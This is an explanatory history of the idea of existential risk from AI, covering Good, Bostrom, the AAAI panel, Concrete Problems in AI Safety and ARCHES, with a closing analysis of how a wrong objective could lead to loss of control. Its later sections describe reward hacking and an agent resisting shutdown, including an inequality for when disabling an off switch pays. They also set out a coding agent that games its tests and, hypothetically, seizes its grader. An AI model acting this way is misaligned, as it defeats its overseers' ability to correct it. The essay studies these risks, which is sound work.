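Good did little to separate one danger from another in his 1962 essay. He wrote that superhuman machines would create problems by their own existence, and he named overpopulation, because they would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because their robots would be so efficient. He hoped that the machines would suggest remedies. On the next page he said that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He then imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to merge. He gave no hint that conflict between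 the machines might be a graver kind of problem than unemployment.

In 1965 Good even treated delay in building an ultraintelligent machine as the danger, opening his paper with the claim that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His condition that the machine be docile is a passing remark in a paper mostly about the brain, with about four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value and about twenty on assemblies of brain cells.

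Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the condition the main worry. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this turning point the singularity. Butler had expected machines to domesticate people and Turing had mostly talked about humiliation, but Vinge thought that if people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity, one possibility was the "physical extinction of the human race". Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, identifies this as a step beyond Good.

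Computing was already causing ordinary harms when Vinge wrote about the singularity in 1993. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality had found that a London medical school was screening applicants with a program that marked down women and people with non-European names. Vinge didn't discuss such cases, and he discussed unemployment only as an early symptom of the singularity. People who investigated unfair software and people who wrote about superhuman machines rarely read each other's work, so neither group had any reason to explain how its subject differed from the other's.

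### Beside nuclear war and engineered disease

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Burden, its original mission was to build safe advanced AI, because such a system could do enormous good. Yudkowsky's default scenario was that the first AI able to rewrite itself would quickly gain nearly absolute physical power over the world. He thought people couldn't avoid that but could influence what the AI did with the power. He therefore worked on designing a "Friendly AI", which would act for the benefit of humanity and keep refining its idea of what that meant. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers, though Burden can't say exactly when. In 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

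Yudkowsky was working on the technical problem of how to give the right goals to a machine that people might never get a chance to correct. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom included that problem in a list of eleven ways intelligent life from Earth could die out suddenly, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (microscopic robots that copy themselves) is first, followed by nuclear war and the end of the computer simulation we may be living in. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, just ahead of genetically engineered disease, and asteroids are tenth. Bostrom offered the order only as a starting point for discussion.

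In one short paragraph on superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that programmers might mistakenly make a subgoal the overriding goal. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Wiener's factory owner made the same sort of error, but he stopped making bottles when he went bankrupt. Bostrom's machine is so much more intelligent than people that neither they nor anything else can stop it. Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis.

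Bostrom thought that AI could also ruin the future without killing everyone. A superintelligence might take over and carry out faulty goals, or a small group that controlled the first one might impose its own values on everybody else. He thought a conventional war against robots about as clever as people, the version familiar from films, was extremely unlikely. Like Good, he wanted superintelligence soon. He argued that it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

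So AI entered the category from the study of extinction. For the idea of superintelligence, Bostrom drew on Vinge, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others who wrote about the distant future. None of the paper's 104 references is a study of how a working learning system had failed. This isn't surprising for 2002, when few learning systems made important decisions about people, but it affected how people later thought about the risk. They compared AI with nuclear weapons and plague, where one failure could be final, more often than with faulty software, where people expect occasional failures and fix them. Bostrom chose the risks on his list by severity, and an unfair medical school program was far too minor to qualify, so he never had to explain why a hostile superintelligence was a different sort of thing.

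Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2008 he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI alongside chapters on supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky warned readers not to assume that a machine's mind would resemble a human one. He also distinguished between developers who aim at the wrong thing and developers whose system doesn't work the way they think it does. He illustrated the second problem with a story, which may be a legend, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The pneumonia model that could gain accuracy by recognizing the hospital has the same weakness. Yudkowsky was using an ordinary machine-learning failure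 to explain how an extinction might start, so even then the two subjects were not completely separate.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal, because doing so would help them achieve it. His argument made the danger less dependent on a strange or careless goal. His opening example was a chess-playing robot.

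### The AAAI panel

In the same year, AI researchers began their own inquiry. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, set up a panel on long-term futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and promised to respond to concerns about the loss of human control.

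The panel had 25 members, including its two chairs. Among them were the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on the subject; Sebastian Thrun, who had led a winning self-driving car team; and Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were not members. After some months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of splicing genes from different organisms.

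The choice of Asilomar was partly symbolic, but the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), limited the comparison with the biologists who had met there earlier. The biologists had stopped their experiments shortly before their meeting because the technique was advancing so fast. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and some AI researchers found the pace disappointing.

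The panel divided its work among three groups.

| Group | Chair | What its members discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns and control | David McAllester | An intelligence explosion, the singularity, large-scale loss of control, and ways to check what complex systems might do |
| Shorter-term challenges | Milind Tambe | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, systems that can explain their reasoning, and use of AI by criminals or hostile governments |
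| Ethical and legal issues | David Waltz | Liability for unforeseen behaviour, advice on medical treatment or weapons targets, and machines that appear to have feelings |

AAAI's page lists Tambe's group under a different name, "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", so the group's subject may have narrowed during the study.

The panel was "overall skeptical" about the long-term questions. Its members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, a singularity or a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. McAllester's group regarded these mainly as worries of the general public, futurists and science fiction writers. It suggested telling people that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and refocusing attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But the panelists also shared the view that more research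 on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help work out how likely the different versions were.

Horvitz and Selman reported the scepticism but gave very little of the reasoning behind it. They put no number on the "low likelihood" and didn't say where Good's argument or Omohundro's went wrong. Their main evidence was the slow pace of progress, which changed about three years later when, in Burden's chronology, the deep learning revolution began. Even in 2009, slow progress was only evidence about timing, and couldn't show that people would be able to control a superhuman machine once they had one. But Good's deadlines had already passed, and nobody in 2009 had a system on which to test methods of controlling superhuman machines, so a researcher who wanted to do something useful could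 reasonably have chosen to work on privacy.

AI researchers themselves made this early split between long-term and short-term concerns, years before the AI ethics community formed around audits such as *Gender Shades*. The panel's short-term agenda includes privacy, explanations and liability, but Horvitz and Selman don't mention discrimination, as a later agenda probably would have.

The panel and Bostrom both separated takeover from everyday problems, but for unrelated reasons. Bostrom did so because takeover would be so much worse, and the panel because it seemed unlikely and little could be done about it yet. If loss of control came to look probable, the panel's reason would no longer apply, but Bostrom's still would. The panel seems to have given little weight to severity when it sorted its topics. It assigned the use of AI by hostile governments to the short-term group and the targeting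 of weapons to the ethics group, although either could kill a great many people.

Press coverage did not always reflect the reassurance. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### The founders' values

Some critics think this history counts against the category itself. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, came out of a cluster of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism and that they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the same circles produced both the race to build such machines and the fear that the machines will destroy humanity, and both draw money and attention away from people whom existing systems harm.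 Gebru had co-written *Gender Shades*, and Torres had tried to fix the definition of existential risk in 2015 before turning against the movement around it.

Bostrom's 2002 paper draws heavily on transhumanism. Of its four classes of disaster, only sudden extinction can be described without the word "posthuman", which Bostrom uses for a society of "technologically highly enhanced beings" with greater abilities and much longer lives. In the other three, humanity never reaches that state, reaches a very narrow version of it, or reaches it and then slowly loses what it values. One entry, "technological arrest", is the possibility that the transition turns out to be too difficult. Bostrom also considers the premise that a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. On that premise, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be "a major existential risk"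 unless those people could be kept alive until then. He leaves open whether to accept the premise.

The link to eugenics is weaker but real. Bostrom's list includes "dysgenic" pressures, in which less intelligent people have more children until an advanced society can no longer sustain itself. He gave this little weight because evolution is slow, IQ scores had been rising, and he expected parents to be able to choose their children's genes before long. Good had written in 1962 that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope for an explosion in science and art would be "specially bred men and women". Some of the founders found such ideas natural to think about, but these passages don't show that fear of a machine takeover depends on them.

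The usual reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The reply is fairly strong here because people with quite different values had already described the danger. Butler's Cellarius wanted to smash the machines and return to a primitive life. Wiener didn't want posthumans either, and ended his article by warning against the "naive assumption" that faster use of new powers is always better. A machine that takes the solar system apart would also kill everyone who never wanted enhancement.

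Where an idea came from matters when people have to take somebody's word for a risk. Price's answer to Pascal's mugging relied on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, so it is fair to ask whether they had other reasons to find the idea attractive. The same question applies to the AAAI panel, whose members had careers in the field they were telling the public not to fear.

The founders' values can also affect which outcomes count as disasters. For example, the peaceful farming society is an existential disaster under Bostrom's 2002 scheme, but Cellarius would have considered it a rescue.

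## How machine-learning researchers took up the problem, 2014 to 2022

The AAAI panel saw no need to hurry, mainly because AI was progressing slowly, but within about five years progress was no longer slow. Selman, who co-chaired the panel, wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

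The main cause was that machines had started to see and hear. Researchers had spent fifty years on programs that reason, search and plan, assuming that something else would describe the surroundings to them. Selman considered even Stanley, the car with which Sebastian Thrun's team won a desert race in 2005, to be "blind". Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, removed much of this obstacle. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman conceded that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This is awkward for the panel, because the experts who were comfortable with slow progress had not foreseen deep learning.

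Selman's "good fraction" is an impression, not a count, and he found no agreement about what to do. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 could contain their dangerous experiments, but AI researchers would struggle to restrict face recognition, which already existed. He saw more promise in safeguards inside the systems, such as proofs that a program stays within set limits, or a second program that monitors the first. Researchers could work on those without first agreeing on how likely a takeover was.

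### *Superintelligence* and the open letter

In July 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which expanded his short paragraph from 2002 into a book. He argued that a machine far smarter than people could have almost any goal and would probably resist correction, for much the same reasons Omohundro had given, so people might get only one chance to choose the goal well. Elon Musk recommended the book within weeks, and in January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. But Bostrom was writing about machines that didn't exist, and even a machine-learning researcher convinced by the book would not have known what experiment to run.

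The institute held a conference that same month and released an open letter, which later collected over 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed the kinds of research that the letter supported in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They called their list a natural continuation of efforts such as the AAAI panel, although that panel had wanted to steer attention away from the long-term questions.

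"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists short-term priorities that include unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and four ways of making systems robust. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means making sure that meeting them doesn't lead to unwanted behavior. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, for example, could keep dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means that people can still correct it once it is running. The long-term priorities apply the same four headings to machines that might outperform people at most mental tasks.

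The panel had set this worry aside as unlikely, but Russell and colleagues treated it as an extreme case of an ordinary engineering problem. They needed to assume only that the chance of building such machines was not negligible. They compared the research to home insurance, and recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story gives reason to distrust confident denials, but it doesn't make any particular forecast more likely.

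The letter called for people to enjoy AI's benefits while avoiding its "potential pitfalls". Somebody worried about lawsuits over self-driving cars could sign that as easily as somebody worried about human extinction, so the signatures don't show how many researchers feared extinction.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four other researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of real AI systems. It sorted them by where the design goes wrong. Designers may write down the wrong objective. They may know what they want but find it impractical to check often. Or they may have the right objective but a learning process that fails. The paper derived five problems from these categories and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans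 offices.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Move a block past vases that stand in new places each time |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing the job | It switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | Give an agent the means to distort its own perceptions |
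| Scalable oversight | People can't afford to check the real goal often | It treats a stray phone like a sweet wrapper | Reveal the reward in only a tenth of practice runs |
| Safe exploration | Trying things out is itself dangerous | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build toy worlds with traps that a careful agent could foresee |
| Distributional shift | The new setting differs from the training | It washes the office pets with soap | Train a speech recognizer that can tell when it is unsure |

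The obvious repairs are harder than they look. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalize the robot for any change to the room:

$$R'(s_t)=R(s_t)-\lambda\,d(s_t,s_0)$$

Here $R(s_t)$ is the reward for cleaning when the room is in state $s_t$, $d(s_t,s_0)$ measures how much the room has changed from its starting state, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. But this robot would also try to stop people from moving their own chairs, since their changes count against it too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. That solves the problem with the chairs, but standing still isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The designer still has to define $d$ as well, and a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes the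 room.

Reward hacking had already happened in real systems. In one experiment, an automated design process meant to produce a circuit that would keep time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues thought developers could usually correct such failures in simple systems, at the cost of, say, some advertising revenue. They expected more trouble from agents that act over long periods, because an agent that has found an easy way to score has no reason to stop. They also noted that some physical device has to compute the reward, and that a capable enough agent could tamper with it. If a person is part of that process, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm the person. Although the paper was about an office robot, the behavior it described is a plausible way for loss of control to begin.

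### What the paper left out

Amodei and colleagues supported research on privacy, fairness, security and abuse, but listed these near the end of their paper as related problems outside its subject. Security and abuse are easy enough to separate from accidents because somebody intends the harm, but fairness is harder to separate. The programs that mislabelled a third of darker-skinned women behaved in a harmful way that nobody intended, so they fit the paper's definition of an accident even though its list would class the failure as a fairness problem. If unbalanced training data was the reason, the failure was also very close to distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the topics overlap, but many later readers treated them as separate.

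"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not argue from superintelligence. It said that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. It assigned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes to a "futurist community" whose work it described as more philosophical and largely unrelated to modern machine learning. The two groups had ties, though. Christiano, one of the paper's six co-authors, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, the acknowledgements thank Toby Ord, and Yudkowsky's institute had already studied tampering with rewards.

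In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems* while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous, and said the paper reads perfectly well that way. He credited the paper and Russell's agenda with making it normal to talk about safety in a field where grant applications had mentioned only benefits.

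The term "AI safety" became confusing. According to Critch, people who cared about extinction began using it as a euphemism for preventing extinction. He had heard many times that the navigation of self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", although a car killing a pedestrian is a very clear case of an accident as *Concrete Problems* defined it in 2016. Later descriptions of the field also emphasize extinction, which fits the community better than it fits that paper. Andrus and colleagues named extinction as the field's distinctive risk scenario, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents *Concrete Problems* as an operational version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns.

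### Three of the problems tested on real failures

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024, first written for a 2020 workshop), Raji and Dobbe compared three of the five problems with real failures and concluded that the technical design was often not the main cause.

They used two fatal crashes to illustrate safe exploration. In the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any moment, but he had come to rely on it too much. The Tesla crash fits the, term "safe exploration" only loosely, because Amodei and colleagues meant a machine that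 tries out actions to learn from them, and the driver was just using a product he had bought.

As their example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations using its subscribers' ratings. Subscribers sued over their privacy, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. The harm was not an oversight, because the company stood to gain from the data while other people bore the risk. A better-specified objective would have helped only if the company wanted one.

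Their example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser built with IBM's Watson system. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from learning from patient records, so it learned from published guidelines and studies. Regulators then approved a strikingly effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

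Raji and Dobbe picked these cases, so the cases don't show how often organizations are to blame, and Uber's software also failed. But organizational failures matter for graver risks too. Researchers who work on keeping powerful systems under control often study how to build an off switch that the system won't resist. The Uber and Tesla cars both had a working equivalent, but nobody used it in time.

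### Safety and existential safety

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wanted to discuss existential risk openly, since "AI safety" had become a polite term for it. No technical research agenda that they knew of discussed existential risk at length. They thought one reason was that most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which researchers found easier to explain. They proposed 29 research directions and made three claims about how existential safety relates to ordinary safety.

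They began by claiming that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, because their abilities and uses were too limited. They gave little argument for this, and in June 2020 little was needed. The judgement applied only to the systems of that year and would have to be checked again for later ones.

They also claimed that solving present safety problems could help later. A method that keeps self-driving cars from killing people might work on more powerful systems, but if developers wrongly assume that it does, their overconfidence will do harm. Finally, they claimed that present problems not usually about physical safety, such as fairness and accountability, could become existential once AI has far more influence over the world, much as a badly governed institution can endanger the public. This made fairness, which Amodei and colleagues had left outside safety, part of it again.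 On this view a biased loan decision and human extinction are still different kinds of harm, but research on preventing the first may help prevent the second.

Critch and Krueger counted only extinction as an existential risk, because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everybody agrees that it would be bad. Their standard is narrower than Bostrom's and leaves out a permanent takeover that keeps people alive. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a response to their work, supports their choice but notes that even extinction has unclear cases, such as a future in which everyone has replaced themselves with a digital copy.

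To justify the effort, they cited a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if machines came to outperform people at every task. About 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. Only about a fifth of those invited had replied. From conversations at conferences, Critch estimated that at least 30% of researchers acknowledged the danger in some way, up from roughly none six years earlier. Others often replied that robots couldn't yet fold laundry. He admitted that he was hearing from people polite enough to talk to him about it.

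### Near-term and long-term

Many researchers described the division as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, saw two seemingly separate communities, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other on less certain ones such as machines with broad superhuman abilities. They thought the separation was a mistake because today's policies and collaborations could affect the distant future, and people working on present harms could use the other community's forecasts.

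In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because they found that even a single author might define the first by when a problem arises and the second by how advanced the machines are. This led to arguments at cross purposes. In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue, against Bostrom, that experts didn't expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said it would come soon.

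Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four separate scales: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far ahead its effects lie (impacts), how well people understand the problem (certainty), and how large the effects might be (extremity).

| Scale | Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Permanent takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Far beyond anything in use in 2020 |
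| Impacts | Immediate | Later, though how much later is in dispute |
| Certainty | High: testers have measured the error rates | Low: it has never happened |
| Extremity | Ruinous for the person, but small in scale | All of humanity |

These two risks are at opposite ends of every scale, which is why the simple labels seem to work. Other risks are mixed, such as the risk that injustice from today's algorithms could become permanent, which combines current capabilities with distant impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting that combination, and classed their own work under it.

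Permanence is half of the severity test, but it isn't one of the four scales. If a machine killed everybody next year, that would be an existential catastrophe even though its impacts were near-term. "Long-term" is therefore a poor synonym for "existential", and using it that way invites the reply that the problem can wait.

Certainty seems to be the scale that divided researchers most, because the most extreme risks tend to be the least understood. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone read him as doubting that anybody could do useful work on the problem yet. Someone can hold that view and still agree that a takeover would be the worst possible outcome.

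### How the safety community formed

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe how people worried about existential risk from AI formed a field with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It grew from the early 2000s out of several overlapping groups. Some members came from the study of existential risk, and others from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or from longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight.

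They argue that four activities sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risk, and follows safety research on the community's forums. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave a great deal of money to the community. His exchange went bankrupt within the year and the fund dissolved, but the community continued.

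Ahmed and colleagues did not study the AI ethics community in depth, so their work can't show that this community recruits differently. It does give a reason to be careful about treating agreement as evidence. If career advisers and prize judges favour people who already accept the argument, agreement among those people is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who came to accept it independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that AI safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks by working outside universities but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

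There was also dissent inside the community. Garfinkel, who worked at the institute Bostrom had founded, wrote on an effective altruism forum, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority.

### Whether "safety" should mean catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose a broad definition of AI safety that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They reject definitions limited to catastrophic harm from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering. They argue that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

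Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad definition of safety better explains what safety researchers do. Most of the technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods apply to harms of any size. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They also argue on practical grounds that a field concerned only with catastrophe will pass over projects and experts that could have prevented other harm, and that companies will be able to talk about safety while resisting rules for the products they sell now. They therefore want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They deny that catastrophic risks would be neglected, since work on them would still get funding whenever it promised to reduce harm the most, although they suspect that other work usually would reduce it more.

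Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument compares an ideal field with a flawed one. In the broad field they imagine, funders choose projects purely by how much harm each will prevent, but nobody knows how to compare the harm prevented by an audit of face recognition with that prevented by research on a takeover that has never happened. They say themselves that work on existing systems is much easier to assess, and a real committee would probably favour it for that reason alone. This seems a good argument for setting some money aside for catastrophic risks, though not for reserving the word "safety" for any one group.

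Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also uses "AI safety" broadly, but thinks that work on aligning highly capable systems needs its own rules. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent in most of AI, but if the other 0.1% could include something irreversible, the average hardly matters, and researchers have to show that certain failures won't happen at all. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample was tiny, he coded it alone, and by his own margin of error the true share of papers citing such a test could be as high as 28%.

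Harding and Kirk-Giannini would oppose a separate discipline under any name, because they think many of the catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers already study. This is plausible for some risks, such as AI that undermines elections. It is less obvious for a machine that resists correction, because fixing a faulty system usually depends on someone being able to switch it off and change it.

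## The causal test: how a wrong objective could become a loss of control

An AI agent with a wrong objective might act to prevent its own correction. If it can plan, and correction would lower its score, then correction is another obstacle to plan around. By contrast, a face classifier that makes errors does nothing to stop its owner from retraining it, and an asteroid that could kill everyone won't change course in response to a defence. This difference is why people apply the word "existential" above all to misaligned, highly capable agents and not to AI in general.

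The causal test, unlike the severity test, concerns how a bad outcome would come about. The usual account has five steps. Developers train a system on an objective that differs from what they want. The system can plan and act in many places. Resources and continued operation help it achieve its objective, whatever the objective is. Its behavior defeats people's attempts to correct it. Finally, nobody can undo the result.

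All five steps have to happen, so the probability of the whole chain is

$$P=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5$$

where each $p$ is the probability of one step given that the earlier ones have happened. At 80% a step, the total is 33%. At 50% it is 3%, and at 20% it is 0.03%. Two people who disagree about each step by a factor of four therefore end up a thousandfold apart. The formula can mislead, though, because anyone can make a danger look remote by splitting it into enough steps and treating them as unrelated. A system that plans well enough to collect resources is also more likely to get round its overseers, so the later probabilities should be higher than they look in isolation.

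### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Wiener's bottle factory and the office-cleaning robot both had a wrong objective. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence would not necessarily lead a machine to drop such an objective. Burden explains that, under the thesis, any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, because Bostrom means by intelligence only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for only a million paperclips doesn't help, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. It therefore has a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into counting equipment.

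The thesis only establishes that such a machine is possible. It gives no reason to expect one.

Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal will develop "drives" such as self-protection and self-improvement, which would help explain how a wrong objective could lead to a loss of control. Bostrom generalized the idea as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same intermediate ones. The word "drives" can mislead, since the argument doesn't require the machine to fear death or enjoy power.

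A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose an agent gains $V$ if it finishes its task and would finish with probability $p$ if left alone. There is a probability $q$ that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch costs it $c$. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect $(1-q)pV$, and if it disables the switch it can expect $pV-c$. Disabling the switch pays when

$$q\,p\,V>c$$

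This inequality has no term for the task. With $V=100$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the agent gains by disabling the switch whenever $c$ is less than 9. Good monitoring raises $c$, because an agent that tampers with its switch may lose everything if somebody notices. Greater capability lowers $c$, because it makes tampering easier. So "almost any goal" is an overstatement for a weak system under close supervision, but it becomes more accurate as the system's capabilities outgrow its supervisors' ability to monitor it.

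The obvious repair, rewarding the agent for being switched off, does not work well with any fixed reward, according to a result by Soares and colleagues that Burden describes. The agent resists shutdown if the reward is too small, and provokes people into pressing the button if it is too large. Making the reward exactly equal to what the agent expects from carrying on also fails. If both are 50 points, the agent can take a gamble with an even chance of 100 or 0, and force a shutdown whenever it gets 0 to collect 50 instead. This raises its average to 75, so the agent takes wild risks.

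All this assumes an agent that maximizes its expected score. Burden points out that people don't obviously behave like this and it is unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would. A language model that learned from human writing may not either, although rewarding it for completed tasks presumably pushes it toward maximizing.

### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger thought the argument did not need the agent to be superintelligent. Many discussions assume superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, but this invites long disputes about whether intelligence is a single quantity. Critch and Krueger instead proposed a condition called prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people alive at the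 time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try.

They suggest three abilities, any one of which might be enough. The system might outdo the world's best scientists, engineers and industrial firms put together. It might copy itself and use up physical resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. Or it might be so persuasive that nations hand over control of what they own. They compare a fast-copying system to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent in any sense, because it only has to get past the immune system.

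Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if humans could not survive its deployment. Prepotence therefore does not imply harm by definition, but they think an arbitrary prepotent system would probably be misaligned. People need oxygen, liquid water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work under the sea and on Mars. A large, unstoppable change to the planet could remove one of the conditions people need in many ways, much as a planet picked at random would be deadly.

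The definition is too strict in one respect. People seldom all agree, so a system that a united humanity could stop might be unstoppable in practice if half the world depended on it for food or income. Critch and Krueger mention but set aside a similar case, in which people could prevent their extinction at every point but never do. Still, prepotence replaces the vague question of how clever a machine is with the better question of whether anybody could stop it. Since the answer depends on the system's access as well as its ability, a system can become prepotent after its release.

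### One coding agent at three levels

Consider an agent that writes software and gets its reward from automatic tests. Its score is the share of $m$ tests that its program passes:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_j)=y_j\big]$$

Here $g$ is the program, $x_j$ is a test input and $y_j$ is the expected output. The term in bold is 1 if the program's output matches the expected output and 0 if it doesn't. A program that only stores the $m$ expected outputs gets a perfect score but is useless for any other input. This is reward hacking, like the cleaning robot that switched off its vision. The table keeps this defect the same and varies what the agent can do and what it can access.

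| Agent | Abilities and access | What it does to raise its score | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined | Edits the files of one project and stops when the task ends | Copies the expected outputs into the program | Read the code, reject it and repair the tests |
| Connected | Works for days, reaches the internet, finds passwords, cooperates with other agents | Breaks into other computers to learn how the grader works or to alter it | End the runs, cancel the passwords and rebuild the damaged systems |
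| Beyond recall (hypothetical) | Runs on computers its developers don't control and replaces copies faster than people can delete them | Takes over the grader and stops anyone from changing it back | Nothing that works |

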